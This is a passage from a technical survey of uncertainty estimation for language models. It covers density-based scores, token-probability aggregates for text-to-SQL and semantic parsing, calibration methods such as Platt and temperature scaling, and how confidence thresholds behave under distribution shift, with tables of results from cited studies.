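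The original form of the score, however, has done badly at predicting quality. Vashurin and colleagues found density scores weak, and Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) confirmed this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. In most of their tests on summaries and question answering, MD and RMD computed from averaged vectors had a PRR near or below zero, no better than random. The exception was a set of school mathematics problems, where plain sequence probability still did better.

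A general language model also has no manageable training set from which to compute a mean. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore changed what the distance is measured from:

1. Run the model on a set of training questions and keep only its good answers, which are exact matches on some tasks and answers with an AlignScore above 0.3 on others.
2. Fit a mean and covariance to the vectors of individual tokens in those answers, separately for each layer.
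3. For a new answer, compute each token's distance in each layer, then average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
4. Compress these numbers to ten and train a linear regression to predict answer quality from them.
5. Bring in the sequence probability, either as another input to the regression or through a separate rule that combines the two scores.

The result measures distance from the model's good answers, and it needs at least a few hundred graded answers to train. Keeping only the good answers raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets. The middle layers usually worked best.

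The table compares the two versions with sequence probability for Llama, using relative distances. "Same" means the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and "Other" means the dataset under test was left out of training. Quality is measured by accuracy for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and by AlignScore for the rest.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Regression, same | Regression, other | Combining rule, same | Combining rule, other |
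|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum dialogues | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.297 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD (medical) | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.506 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.653 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.609 | 0.770 |

Adding the token-level distances to sequence probability helped considerably when the training questions came from the same dataset as the test questions. When they came from other datasets, the regression did worse than sequence probability on the medical questions and on TruthfulQA. The combining rule never did much worse than sequence probability, but it clearly beat it only on SciQ and MMLU. A density score can itself fail on unfamiliar text because it depends on examples of good answers to similar questions.

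The two versions added only 5–8% to running time, whereas methods that sample several answers added more than 300%. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test models larger than 9 billion parameters.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) extends the idea by also measuring each token's distance from the tokens of incorrect answers. A token that lies close to correct answers and far from incorrect ones deserves more confidence. The method feeds both distances and the model's original confidence into a trained calibrator.

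### When unfamiliar text lies closer than familiar text

Distances can also rank texts backwards, as perplexity did on CNN/Daily Mail. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) describes each text by nine numbers that summarise how its internal vectors change from layer to layer in Qwen3-0.6B, a small decoder-only model. Ordinary tweets were the reference group and hateful tweets were the unfamiliar group. A classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644, so the nine numbers contained useful information. The Mahalanobis distance computed from the same numbers had an AUROC of 0.444, below the 0.5 expected by chance, because it tended to place hateful tweets closer to the reference group than ordinary tweets.

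Saghir explains this by splitting a group's average distance into two parts:

average MD of a group = MD of the group's mean + spread of the group around its own mean

In the two-dimensional example, the training points have an average MD of 2, which comes entirely from their spread. Suppose an unfamiliar group has its mean at (1, 1), which has an MD of 0.67, and a covariance a quarter as large, which contributes 0.5. Its average MD is 1.17. Although the group is off-centre, its points are so close together that on average they look more typical than the training data.

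The hateful tweets had this pattern, with a more distant mean and a tighter spread. When Saghir widened their spread to match that of the ordinary tweets, the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545. The same adjustment made spam detection worse, and it requires labels that a detector in use would not have. Ten other evaluations showed no clear reversal, with five AUROCs above chance and five inconclusive.

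Spread might also explain why Ren and colleagues' distances ranked legal text as familiar. Legal sentences follow fixed formulas, so they could form a tight cluster. That would explain an AUROC below 0.5 better than shared vocabulary does, but neither study tested this.

Text length can produce the opposite error by making a detector look better than it is. One of the scores that Saghir adapted from earlier work detected spam messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but its AUROC fell to 0.530 among messages of similar length. Chat dialogues and news articles differ in length as well as content, so length may also explain some of the near-perfect detection of dialogues in 2022.

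## Questions answered with entities and database queries

Many question-answering systems output something more structured than prose. The output may be an entity from a knowledge graph, a database of facts linking things such as Bucharest and Romania. It may also be a logical form, which is an expression that a program can execute, or a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Semantic parsing is the task of turning a question into a logical form or a query.

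One wrong token can make a database query return the wrong answer, whereas a summary with one poor word can still be useful. For example, if a user asks which staff joined after 2020, the model might write `SELECT name FROM staff WHERE review_year > 2020` when the right column is `hire_year`. The query runs and returns a plausible list of names, so the user can't tell from the list that it answers a different question.

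Structured output makes correctness easier to check. An evaluator can run the model's query and a reference query and compare the results, so a query that lists its conditions in a different order still counts as right. This makes semantic parsing a cleaner test of confidence scores than summarisation, where quality metrics often conflict.

### What each aggregate hides

Suppose a model writes a 20-token query and gives 19 tokens a probability of 0.99 each and one column name a probability of 0.50. The product of the token probabilities is 0.41, their geometric mean is 0.96, and their minimum is 0.50. The table compares this query with three others.

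| Query | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 tokens at 0.99, one column name at 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 88 tokens at 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 20 tokens at 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 tokens at 0.99, one of them a wrong column | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

As in prose, the geometric mean obscures the one uncertain token. The product is lower when a token is uncertain, but it can be just as low for a long query with no weak point as for a query with one token whose probability is near 0.5. The minimum identifies the uncertain column but doesn't reflect uncertainty spread over many tokens. The third query has a minimum of 0.90, but if its probabilities were accurate, all 20 tokens would be right only 12% of the time. No aggregate reveals the wrong column in the last query, because the model gave it a high probability.

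### Probabilities under a grammar

Some systems let the model write only tokens that keep the query valid. At each step, grammar-constrained decoding sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and divides the rest by V, the total probability of the valid tokens:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / V

Suppose a question asks about pay, but the database has no column for it. The model gives 0.60 to "pay", 0.30 to "grade" and 0.10 to "bonus", and only "grade" and "bonus" are real columns. If the grammar includes the column names, V is 0.40, so "grade" rises to 0.75 and "bonus" to 0.25. Entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.81 bits. If this were the doubtful column in the 20-token query, the product would rise from 0.25 to 0.62.

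The constraint rules out "pay" because no column has that name, but it doesn't help determine whether the user meant "grade" or "bonus", and the model still prefers "grade" by three to one. Rescaling also erases the probability on "pay", which was the best sign that the database could not answer the question. If the grammar allows only one token, rescaling raises its probability to 1, even if the model had given it 0.02.

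Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, measured the calibration of fine-tuned models without constraints, because rescaling could distort the result. They did not measure the size of the distortion. They used constraints to measure the accuracy of models that had seen only a few examples, because those models could seldom write valid programs unaided, but still computed token confidence without constraints. A deployed system can likewise use the grammar to write the query and the original probabilities to score it.

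### Calibration in semantic parsing

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found that most models were fairly well calibrated when turning requests to a digital assistant into small programs, but the same models were substantially overconfident when writing SQL queries. The assistant datasets, SMCalFlow and TreeDST, each have more than 100,000 training examples, while the SQL datasets, Spider and CoSQL, have about 7,000 each.

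On SMCalFlow, scoring a whole program by its minimum token probability gave an ECE of 0.062 for BART-large and 0.083 for T5-large. Scoring by the mean gave 0.169 and 0.180. The choice hardly mattered for MISO, which predicts a graph of program parts instead of a string (0.056 with the minimum, 0.055 with the mean), perhaps because a graph contains fewer brackets and other routine tokens to dilute the average.

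Spider's smaller training set does not explain most of the overconfidence on SQL. Cutting the SMCalFlow training set to Spider's size, 7,794 examples, raised T5-small's token-level ECE from 0.013 to 0.024, still well below its 0.076 on Spider.

Unfamiliar questions are a more likely cause. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme trained a small separate language model on the training questions and used its perplexity to measure how unusual each test question was. As questions became more unusual, accuracy and confidence both fell on SMCalFlow, while on Spider accuracy fell slightly and confidence rose. These are averages over groups of questions, so they don't show that every unusual question made the models more confident. But if confidence rises as accuracy falls, a confidence threshold would tend to accept the questions that the model handles worst. Difficult queries caused a similar problem, and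 ECE was roughly twice as high on the hardest Spider queries as on the easiest.

Part of the overconfidence came from strict marking. Exact matching counts a query as wrong if it uses single quotes where the reference has double quotes, even though both queries return the same results. T5-base looked better calibrated when its queries were marked by their results, but it was still overconfident.

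### Rescaling the probability of a query

If a score ranks queries well but its values are wrong, a developer can correct the values using a set of queries already marked right or wrong. Platt scaling fits two numbers, t and b, and converts a raw score r into a new confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t × r + b)))

With t = 4 and b = −1, for example, a raw product of 0.41 becomes 0.65 and one of 0.82 becomes 0.91. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function instead. Neither method can reverse the order of two queries, so rescaling improves calibration but leaves discrimination almost unchanged.

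*Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) tested this on Spider and on BIRD, a harder benchmark. The queries were written by an OpenAI model and by CodeS, a model specialised for SQL. Several models then computed the probability of every token in each query. The table gives the results for the probabilities computed by Llama 3.1 70B.

| Aggregate | AUROC, Spider | AUROC, BIRD | ECE on Spider, raw → rescaled | ECE on BIRD, raw → rescaled |
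|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.797 | 0.747 | 0.684 → 0.118 | 0.310 → 0.085 |
| Minimum | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.682 → 0.141 | 0.290 → 0.081 |
| Geometric mean | 0.580 | 0.692 | 0.321 → 0.146 | 0.174 → 0.070 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.603 | 0.708 | 0.049 → 0.148 | 0.445 → 0.072 |

The product of the token probabilities ranked queries best on both benchmarks, though its raw values were far too low to read as probabilities. The arithmetic mean's low raw ECE on Spider (0.049) was probably a coincidence, like Gemini's on Python. Rescaling increased its ECE on Spider, and on BIRD, where far fewer queries were right, its ECE was 0.445.

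Ramachandran and Sarawagi rank the minimum second, which agrees with Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme's preference for the minimum over the mean. Their AUROCs support that preference on Spider but not on BIRD, where the arithmetic mean beat the minimum with three of the four scoring models. Bouchard and colleagues, by contrast, found that a minimum usually ranked programs best. The product may succeed partly because it falls with length, and longer queries are often harder, with more places to go wrong. In a summary, length is mostly a nuisance.

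Also, the model that scored a query was often not the one that wrote it. A low product could therefore reflect that Llama would have written a different query, rather than that the original model had low confidence in its own output. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, asking the scoring model directly whether the query was correct worked about as well as the product (AUROC 0.804 on Spider and 0.796 on BIRD), but with the 8-billion-parameter version it worked poorly (0.489 and 0.588).

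A company that automatically runs queries above some confidence level needs the rescaling to work on its own database. Ramachandran and Sarawagi compared rescaling fitted on other databases with rescaling fitted on the same database, using the product of Llama 70B's token probabilities and a threshold of 0.9. Precision is the share of accepted queries that were correct, and recall is the share of correct queries that were accepted.

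| Benchmark | Precision, other databases | Recall, other databases | Precision, same database | Recall, same database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 90.4% | 41.0% | 86.1% | 57.3% |
| BIRD | 72.8% | 2.8% | 65.1% | 8.7% |

They conclude that fitting on the same database works better. It let through more correct queries, but a smaller share of the accepted queries was correct, so the choice depends on how harmful it is to run a wrong one. On BIRD, neither version reached the 90% that the threshold seems to imply. Even the quality of the ranking varied greatly between databases, with AUROCs on Spider ranging from 0.555 for a database about course teaching to 0.927 for one about tennis.

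*Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) confirms that raw probabilities are badly calibrated, and reports that Platt scaling lowered the expected calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B on Spider by 0.37. Its method also generates alternative queries and counts how often parts of the chosen query recur in them. If nine out of ten alternatives filter on `hire_year` but the chosen query filters on `review_year`, its filter is suspect. Adding these frequencies to Platt scaling cut the remaining calibration error by more than half in some cases.

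### One comparison across three tasks

*Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) runs the same tests on translation, summarisation and question answering to see whether token scores detect kinds of unfamiliar input other than unseen databases. It uses mBART, a multilingual version of BART, for translation, BART for summarisation, and a small T5 for questions with answers in the Wikidata knowledge graph.

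The unfamiliar inputs came from other datasets or other languages, or were familiar inputs with their words shuffled. In the table of AUROCs below, the probability is length-normalised and averaged over the outputs found by beam search. The ensemble column uses knowledge uncertainty across several versions of a model, and the density column uses the Mahalanobis distance of the input.

| Unfamiliar input | Probability | Token entropy | Ensemble | Density |
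|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English-German translator* | | | | |
| French sentences | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Audiobook transcripts | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Reddit comments | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Shuffled words | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| *English-Russian translator* | | | | |
| French sentences | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Audiobook transcripts | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
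| Reddit comments | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled words | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| *Summariser of BBC news (XSum)* | | | | |
| Emails | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Debates | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Movie reviews | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| *Summariser of movie reviews* | | | | |
| Emails | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Debates | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| BBC news | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
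| *Questions in English (RuBQ 2.0)* | | | | |
| The same questions in Russian | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Questions from another dataset (Mintaka) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Shuffled words | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

French sentences gave opposite results with the two translation models. The English-German model often copied the French into its output and assigned the copy a high probability. One copy had an uncertainty of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its density score was 0.97. The English-Russian model may have been less prone to copying because its training translations were in Cyrillic, though Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test this.

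The summarisers show a different pattern. Movie reviews got lower probabilities than the other texts, whether the summariser had trained on movie reviews, emails or debates. Token probability therefore seems to have measured how predictable a summary of each kind of text is, which is mostly data uncertainty, rather than how much of that text the model had trained on.

An ensemble did not reliably solve the problem. Its AUROC on Russian questions was only 0.07, so the versions of T5 nearly always disagreed less about them than about English ones. T5 answered "Bucharest" when asked in English for the capital of Romania, but when asked in Russian it produced meaningless fragments with slightly higher confidence. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on frequent tokens when the input is so unlike its training data. Versions that share this fallback would agree with one another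 even when their output is meaningless.

Density scores did best on most rows, and for translation they added about 20% to running time, compared with about 1,000% for an ensemble of five models. But the comparison favours them, because a language-detection program could also separate Russian questions from English ones. T5 also answered the questions without further training on them, so there was no reason to expect its token probabilities to separate the questions treated as familiar from the rest. For the English-Russian translator, density did worse than plain probability on three of the four inputs. The paper calls this disadvantage slight, but on French density scored 0.74 and probability 0.87. A second density score reached 1.00 on the audiobook transcripts, but an operator would have to know to choose it.

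### New combinations of familiar parts

A question can also be unfamiliar even when every part of it is familiar. Google's *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020) introduces CFQ, a set of about 240,000 questions paired with database queries. Its training and test questions share words and sentence patterns but combine them differently. For example, a model might be trained on questions about who directed *Inception* and who produced other films, then be tested on "Who produced *Inception*?".

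Such inputs should be hard to detect. They contain no new words, so a vocabulary check would not flag them. Each token of the query has followed similar tokens before, so the model can give every token a high probability even when it combines them incorrectly. Averaging the model's internal vectors would also discard much of the information about how the parts fit together.

In practice, token scores often detected new combinations. Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021), in *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, trained small models from scratch on CFQ and on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "run twice". Accuracy was close to 100% on familiar combinations. The table shows a transformer's results on new combinations, including the AUROC for separating them from familiar ones.

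| New combinations | Accuracy | AUROC, mean token entropy | AUROC, sequence log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" with other words | 0.4% | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| SCAN, "turn left" with other words | 90.0% | 0.867 | 0.825 |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 0.0% | 0.798 | 0.884 |
| SCAN, different compounds | 1.7% | 0.881 | 0.915 |
| CFQ, different compounds | 17.0% | 0.929 | 0.915 |

The models made almost no errors on these small, regular languages, so they were probably very confident on familiar inputs, which made even slight uncertainty easy to detect. Real questions are less regular, so the same amount of uncertainty would be harder to detect.

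The longer sequences were the hardest to detect by mean entropy. The transformer got every one wrong, and a threshold that caught 90% of them would also have flagged 61.5% of the familiar inputs. Its outputs tended to be too short, which may have made them resemble its outputs on familiar inputs. A recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, reached an AUROC of 0.936 on the same test. An ensemble of three transformers and three recurrent networks reached 0.973 on this test and 0.967 on CFQ.

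The transformer got 90% of the new "turn left" commands right, so a system that withheld its answers because the commands were unfamiliar would mostly have withheld correct ones.

### Withholding queries on unseen databases

In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) used each query's maximum token entropy as a score for detecting errors. A classifier fitted two bell curves to the scores, one for right queries and one for wrong ones, and withheld a query if the curve for wrong queries fitted its score better.

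Three of the four tests use PAUQ, a corrected version of Spider, and cover unseen databases, new query structures on known databases, and queries longer than those in training. The fourth uses questions about hospital records, including some that the database cannot answer. The table shows the results for T5-3B. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Test | Right before filtering | Errors caught | Right answers shown, as a share of all questions | Accuracy of what is shown |
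|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen databases | 70.9% | 81.6% | 26.5% | 83% |
| New query structures | 73.8% | 60.8% | 40.4% | 80% |
| Longer queries | 28.2% | 85.2% | 11.2% | 51% |
| Hospital records | 71.2% | 91.9% | 62.6% | 96% |

On unseen databases, the filter caught four out of five errors but also withheld more than 60% of the right answers. The accuracy of the answers shown rose from 71% to 83%, but users would have seen right answers to only about a quarter of their questions. The results for unseen databases and new structures also varied considerably between runs. In addition, the classifier was trained on half of the unfamiliar test questions, an advantage it would not have when a company connects a new database.

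The filter worked much better on hospital records. The hospital questions involved no major change in database or query structure, and many errors came from unanswerable questions. Somov and Tutubalina found unanswerable questions easier to detect by entropy than wrong queries for answerable ones. When no column fits the question, a model may well spread its probability over several bad ones, but it can still concentrate its probability on one column when it misinterprets a question.

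DAIL-SQL prompts an OpenAI model whose full distribution was not available, so the study used mean log-probability. DAIL-SQL was the most accurate system on unseen databases, at 76.5%, but after filtering it showed a correct answer to only 18.8% of the questions. On new query structures, filtering reduced that share from 86.0% to 1.4%. Averaging may have hidden the probabilities of the few tokens that mattered, although the systems also differed in other ways.

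Other researchers train error detectors on more than token scores. *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL* (2025) trains a model on labeled queries to predict the probability of an error in each part of a query, such as a column or a condition. The model predicted errors far better than mean log-probability, including on databases absent from its training data. Users could also use the estimates for each part to decide which column to check.

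*SQLens* (2025) combines signals from the language model and the database. Suppose a query filters on the country "USA", but the column stores "United States". The model may be very confident in the more common name, but a database check shows that no row matches. Database checks are good at finding wrong values like this, but a query on the wrong column can pass them all. *SQLens* therefore also uses the model to check whether the query fits the question.

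### When execution gives the wrong label

All these results depend on knowing which queries were right, and comparing a query's output with that of a reference query is an imperfect test. Two queries with different meanings can return the same table by chance, especially an empty one. A stricter method runs both queries on several databases built to expose differences, but it also needs a correct reference query.

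Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, had two SQL experts judge the answers of two specialised models on Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 questions. The system generated 50 queries per question and used the share that returned the most common result as its confidence. It then chose a confidence threshold meant to limit wrong answers to 10% of all questions, with withheld answers not counted as wrong. When the labels came from the benchmark's single database, the experts' judgements showed that the two models actually gave wrong answers to 20.0% and 17.2% of all questions.

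Checking answers on several databases did not fully solve the problem. The experts judged only about 37% of the answers the check rejected to be wrong, along with 15–18% of those it accepted. Based on a second expert audit, an estimated 17.5% of the questions had a defective reference query. Liu and colleagues also found that each consistency score looked better when the same databases were used to group the queries and produce the labels. Scores based on token probability did not get this advantage, so a comparison using a single database can make them look worse than they are.

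Wrong labels also limit how good any confidence score can appear. If half the queries were right and 20% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect score would have a measured AUROC of only 0.80. The product reached about that on Spider, where Ramachandran and Sarawagi judged correctness by comparing execution results. Real labelling errors are not random and may be less common on Spider, so the product was not necessarily close to perfect, but some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark.

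## Confidence thresholds carried to new kinds of question

A developer usually sets a confidence threshold before launch, using questions that resemble the training data, but users may ask other kinds of question. The measured accuracy holds only while the questions stay similar. When they change, the system may show far more wrong answers than intended, or withhold most of the right ones. The usual fixes are to rescale the probabilities or train a model to judge them, and both work best on questions similar to those they were fitted on.

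### Choosing a threshold

A threshold trades coverage, the share of questions the system answers, against the error rate among those answers. A risk–coverage curve plots this trade-off. The developer tests the model on questions it did not see in training, marks its answers right or wrong, and picks the lowest threshold that meets the target accuracy. The table gives a hypothetical set of 1,000 such questions.

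| Threshold | Answers shown | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 388 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 550 | 524 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 644 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 820 | 722 | 88% |
| none | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

For a target of 92%, the developer would set the threshold at 0.7 and answer 70% of the questions. Of the 150 answers with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, only 120 (80%) are right, well below the average for all 700 answers above the threshold. With 700 answers, chance also moves the measured accuracy up or down by about one percentage point, so a developer who picks the lowest threshold that meets the target will tend to pick one whose measured accuracy is too high by chance.

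Now suppose users also ask unfamiliar questions. The same threshold accepts the answers to 60% of these, but only 60% of the accepted answers are right. If half of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar, the system answers 350 familiar ones, 322 of them correctly, and 300 unfamiliar ones, 180 of them correctly. Overall, 502 of its 650 answers are right, or 77%.

| Share of unfamiliar questions | Coverage | Accuracy of answers shown |
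|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 92% |
| 10% | 69% | 89% |
| 50% | 65% | 77% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

The drop in accuracy is not visible in the scores. Every answer shown still has a confidence above 0.7, and coverage has fallen by only five points, which a slightly harder batch of familiar questions could also cause. Someone has to mark answers to detect the drop, and 100 of the answers shown would probably be enough here, since the standard error would be about four points and accuracy has fallen by fifteen.

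### SQuAD mixed with other question sets

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) found much the same problem in BERT, an early language model, when they tested it on a mixture of this kind in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. BERT selects a stretch of the passage as its answer instead of writing one, so its confidence was the maximum softmax probability over all possible stretches. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, which used news articles, web search results or harder Wikipedia questions.

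BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those in the other datasets. A developer who wanted 80% accuracy and tested only on SQuAD would therefore have seen no need for a confidence threshold. Without one, accuracy on the mixtures would have averaged about 60%.

When BERT assigned an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer had about an 80% chance of being right if the question came from SQuAD and a 45% chance if it came from elsewhere. BERT's probabilities were lower on the unfamiliar questions, but they fell much less than its accuracy did.

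To fix this, Kamath and colleagues added a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. Its seven inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained and tuned it on 2,000 SQuAD questions and 2,000 questions from a second dataset, which was never the one used in the test. The table gives averages over all 20 pairings of a second dataset with a test dataset.

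| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with BERT also trained on the second dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator raised coverage by about eight points at 80% accuracy, and more than five of those points required no out-of-distribution data. Much of the benefit therefore came from using more information than the top probability. These figures are optimistic for every score because they use the best threshold for each test mixture, which a developer could find only by grading answers from that mixture.

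The calibrator's advantage almost disappeared when all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from unfamiliar datasets. Within either group, softmax probability evidently ranked answers almost as well. It did worse when one threshold was applied to both groups, because the same probability meant a different chance of being correct in each.

Passage length was an important input to the calibrator, and without it coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%. Kamath and colleagues note that passage length differs greatly between datasets, so the calibrator may have partly learned to recognise which dataset a question came from. Recognising the dataset would help less with unfamiliar questions about passages of ordinary length.

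The choice of second dataset mattered too. Questions about web snippets helped with other questions about web snippets, but no second dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When examples from the actual new source were available, training BERT on them and using its ordinary softmax probability beat the calibrator.

Some of the apparent overconfidence came from strict marking, as with SQL. In one pairing, Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the calibrator's most confident errors and found that 62 were valid alternative answers or differed from the reference only in where they began or ended.

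### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a cheaper repair. It uses the softmax temperature, here written τ, to correct the probabilities instead of to vary the output:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

The developer chooses the temperature τ that gives the correct answers in a held-out set the highest probability overall. A τ above 1 flattens the distribution and a τ below 1 sharpens it. Neither changes the order of the options, so temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong first choice in a single prediction.

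Temperature scaling can, however, change which of two questions has the higher confidence. Suppose the leading answer to question A is one logit ahead of a single serious rival, while the leading answer to question B is four logits ahead of nine equal rivals. At temperature τ = 1, the top probabilities are 0.73 for A and 0.86 for B. At τ = 2, they are 0.62 and 0.45. Temperature scaling can therefore affect AUROC and which answers a threshold withholds.

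A single constant τ may not suit two kinds of question. BERT was underconfident on SQuAD, where answers with a probability of 0.6 were right 80% of the time, but overconfident on the other datasets, where such answers were right 45% of the time. No single τ can sharpen the probabilities on SQuAD and flatten them on the other datasets, and a τ fitted on SQuAD alone would have made the overconfidence elsewhere worse.

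The early evidence that this happens in practice comes from classifiers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, fitted temperatures on ordinary held-out data and then gradually changed the inputs. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and slightly distorted photographs, but its ECE rose considerably as the distortion grew. It was still better than no scaling. On online advertisements, when they randomly replaced some of the information about each one, the scaled model had a worse Brier score than the unscaled model.

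Ovadia and colleagues also ran a small test on text. They trained a recurrent network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then tested it on posts from ten other topics, so every answer it could give was wrong. Temperature scaling did not noticeably raise its uncertainty on these posts. Ensembles of ten networks did better here and in most of the other tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. However, they tested only classifiers, and the advantage of ensembles does not carry over reliably to generated text. In the T5 ensemble, the models' predictions agreed more on Russian questions than on English ones.

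In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) show that temperature scaling still works well for language models when the kind of question stays the same. They had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer short factual questions, sampled ten answers to each question, and grouped those with the same meaning. One of their seven confidence scores adds up the geometric-mean token probabilities of the answers in each group and divides by the total for all groups. The table gives this score's results for Qwen 2.5 7B at a temperature of 0.5, which earlier work had used, and at a fitted temperature. The calibration error is a version of ECE with the same number of answers in every bin.

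| Questions | Calibration error, τ = 0.5 | Calibration error, fitted τ | AUROC, τ = 0.5 | AUROC, fitted τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.159 | 0.066 | 0.831 | 0.870 |
| Natural Questions | 0.318 | 0.084 | 0.747 | 0.799 |
| SQuAD | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.654 | 0.702 |

Fitting a single temperature cut the calibration error by more than half on the first two datasets, where the model has to answer from memory. On SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer and calibration was already good, it made calibration slightly worse but still improved ranking. Temperature also affects which answers the model samples and which group ranks first, so rescaling may not account for all of the improvement in ranking.

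Lamb and colleagues fitted a new temperature for every model and dataset, using about 60,000 questions from the same dataset. They defend this as normal practice and cite earlier evidence that models need recalibrating for each new domain. Their results therefore support refitting the temperature when the questions change, but don't show how badly a temperature fitted on one dataset would perform on another.

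Another approach is to improve calibration during training. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trains models on factual questions from PopQA and tests them on TriviaQA. Its method, CALM, had an average calibration error of 0.067 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.085 for ordinary preference training, with accuracy at least as high. The gain is modest, but it carried over to a new dataset in the same format. Label smoothing did not transfer at all. Its calibration error went as high as 1.0, the worst possible value, which a model gets if, for example, it is completely certain and always wrong.

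### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If a model's probabilities mean different things on different questions, the model could be trained to account for the difference. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested what models learn from such training. They trained each of ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would assign to the correct option. The questions covered medicine, arithmetic and a range of academic subjects, and the test topics always differed from the training topics.

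Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on a question (0.04), but after training the correlation averaged 0.73. The two figures measure confidence differently, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number, while the trained confidence came from an extra layer that takes the model's internal vectors as input. But a rise this large is unlikely to come from that difference alone.

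Yax and colleagues then examined whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or something easier to learn, which they call output consistency. It is token entropy over the M answer options, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with high values meaning certainty:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy, as the study defines it, is 0.97 if the first option is correct and 0.01 if another is. Both measures are therefore high when the model is confident and correct, but only consistency is high when it is confident and wrong.

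On arithmetic problems very similar to those in training, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new topics, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence to many medical questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

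Most of the other models behaved the same way. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medicine and academic subjects. Over 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions got further from those used in training, though the relationship was loose (correlation 0.49).

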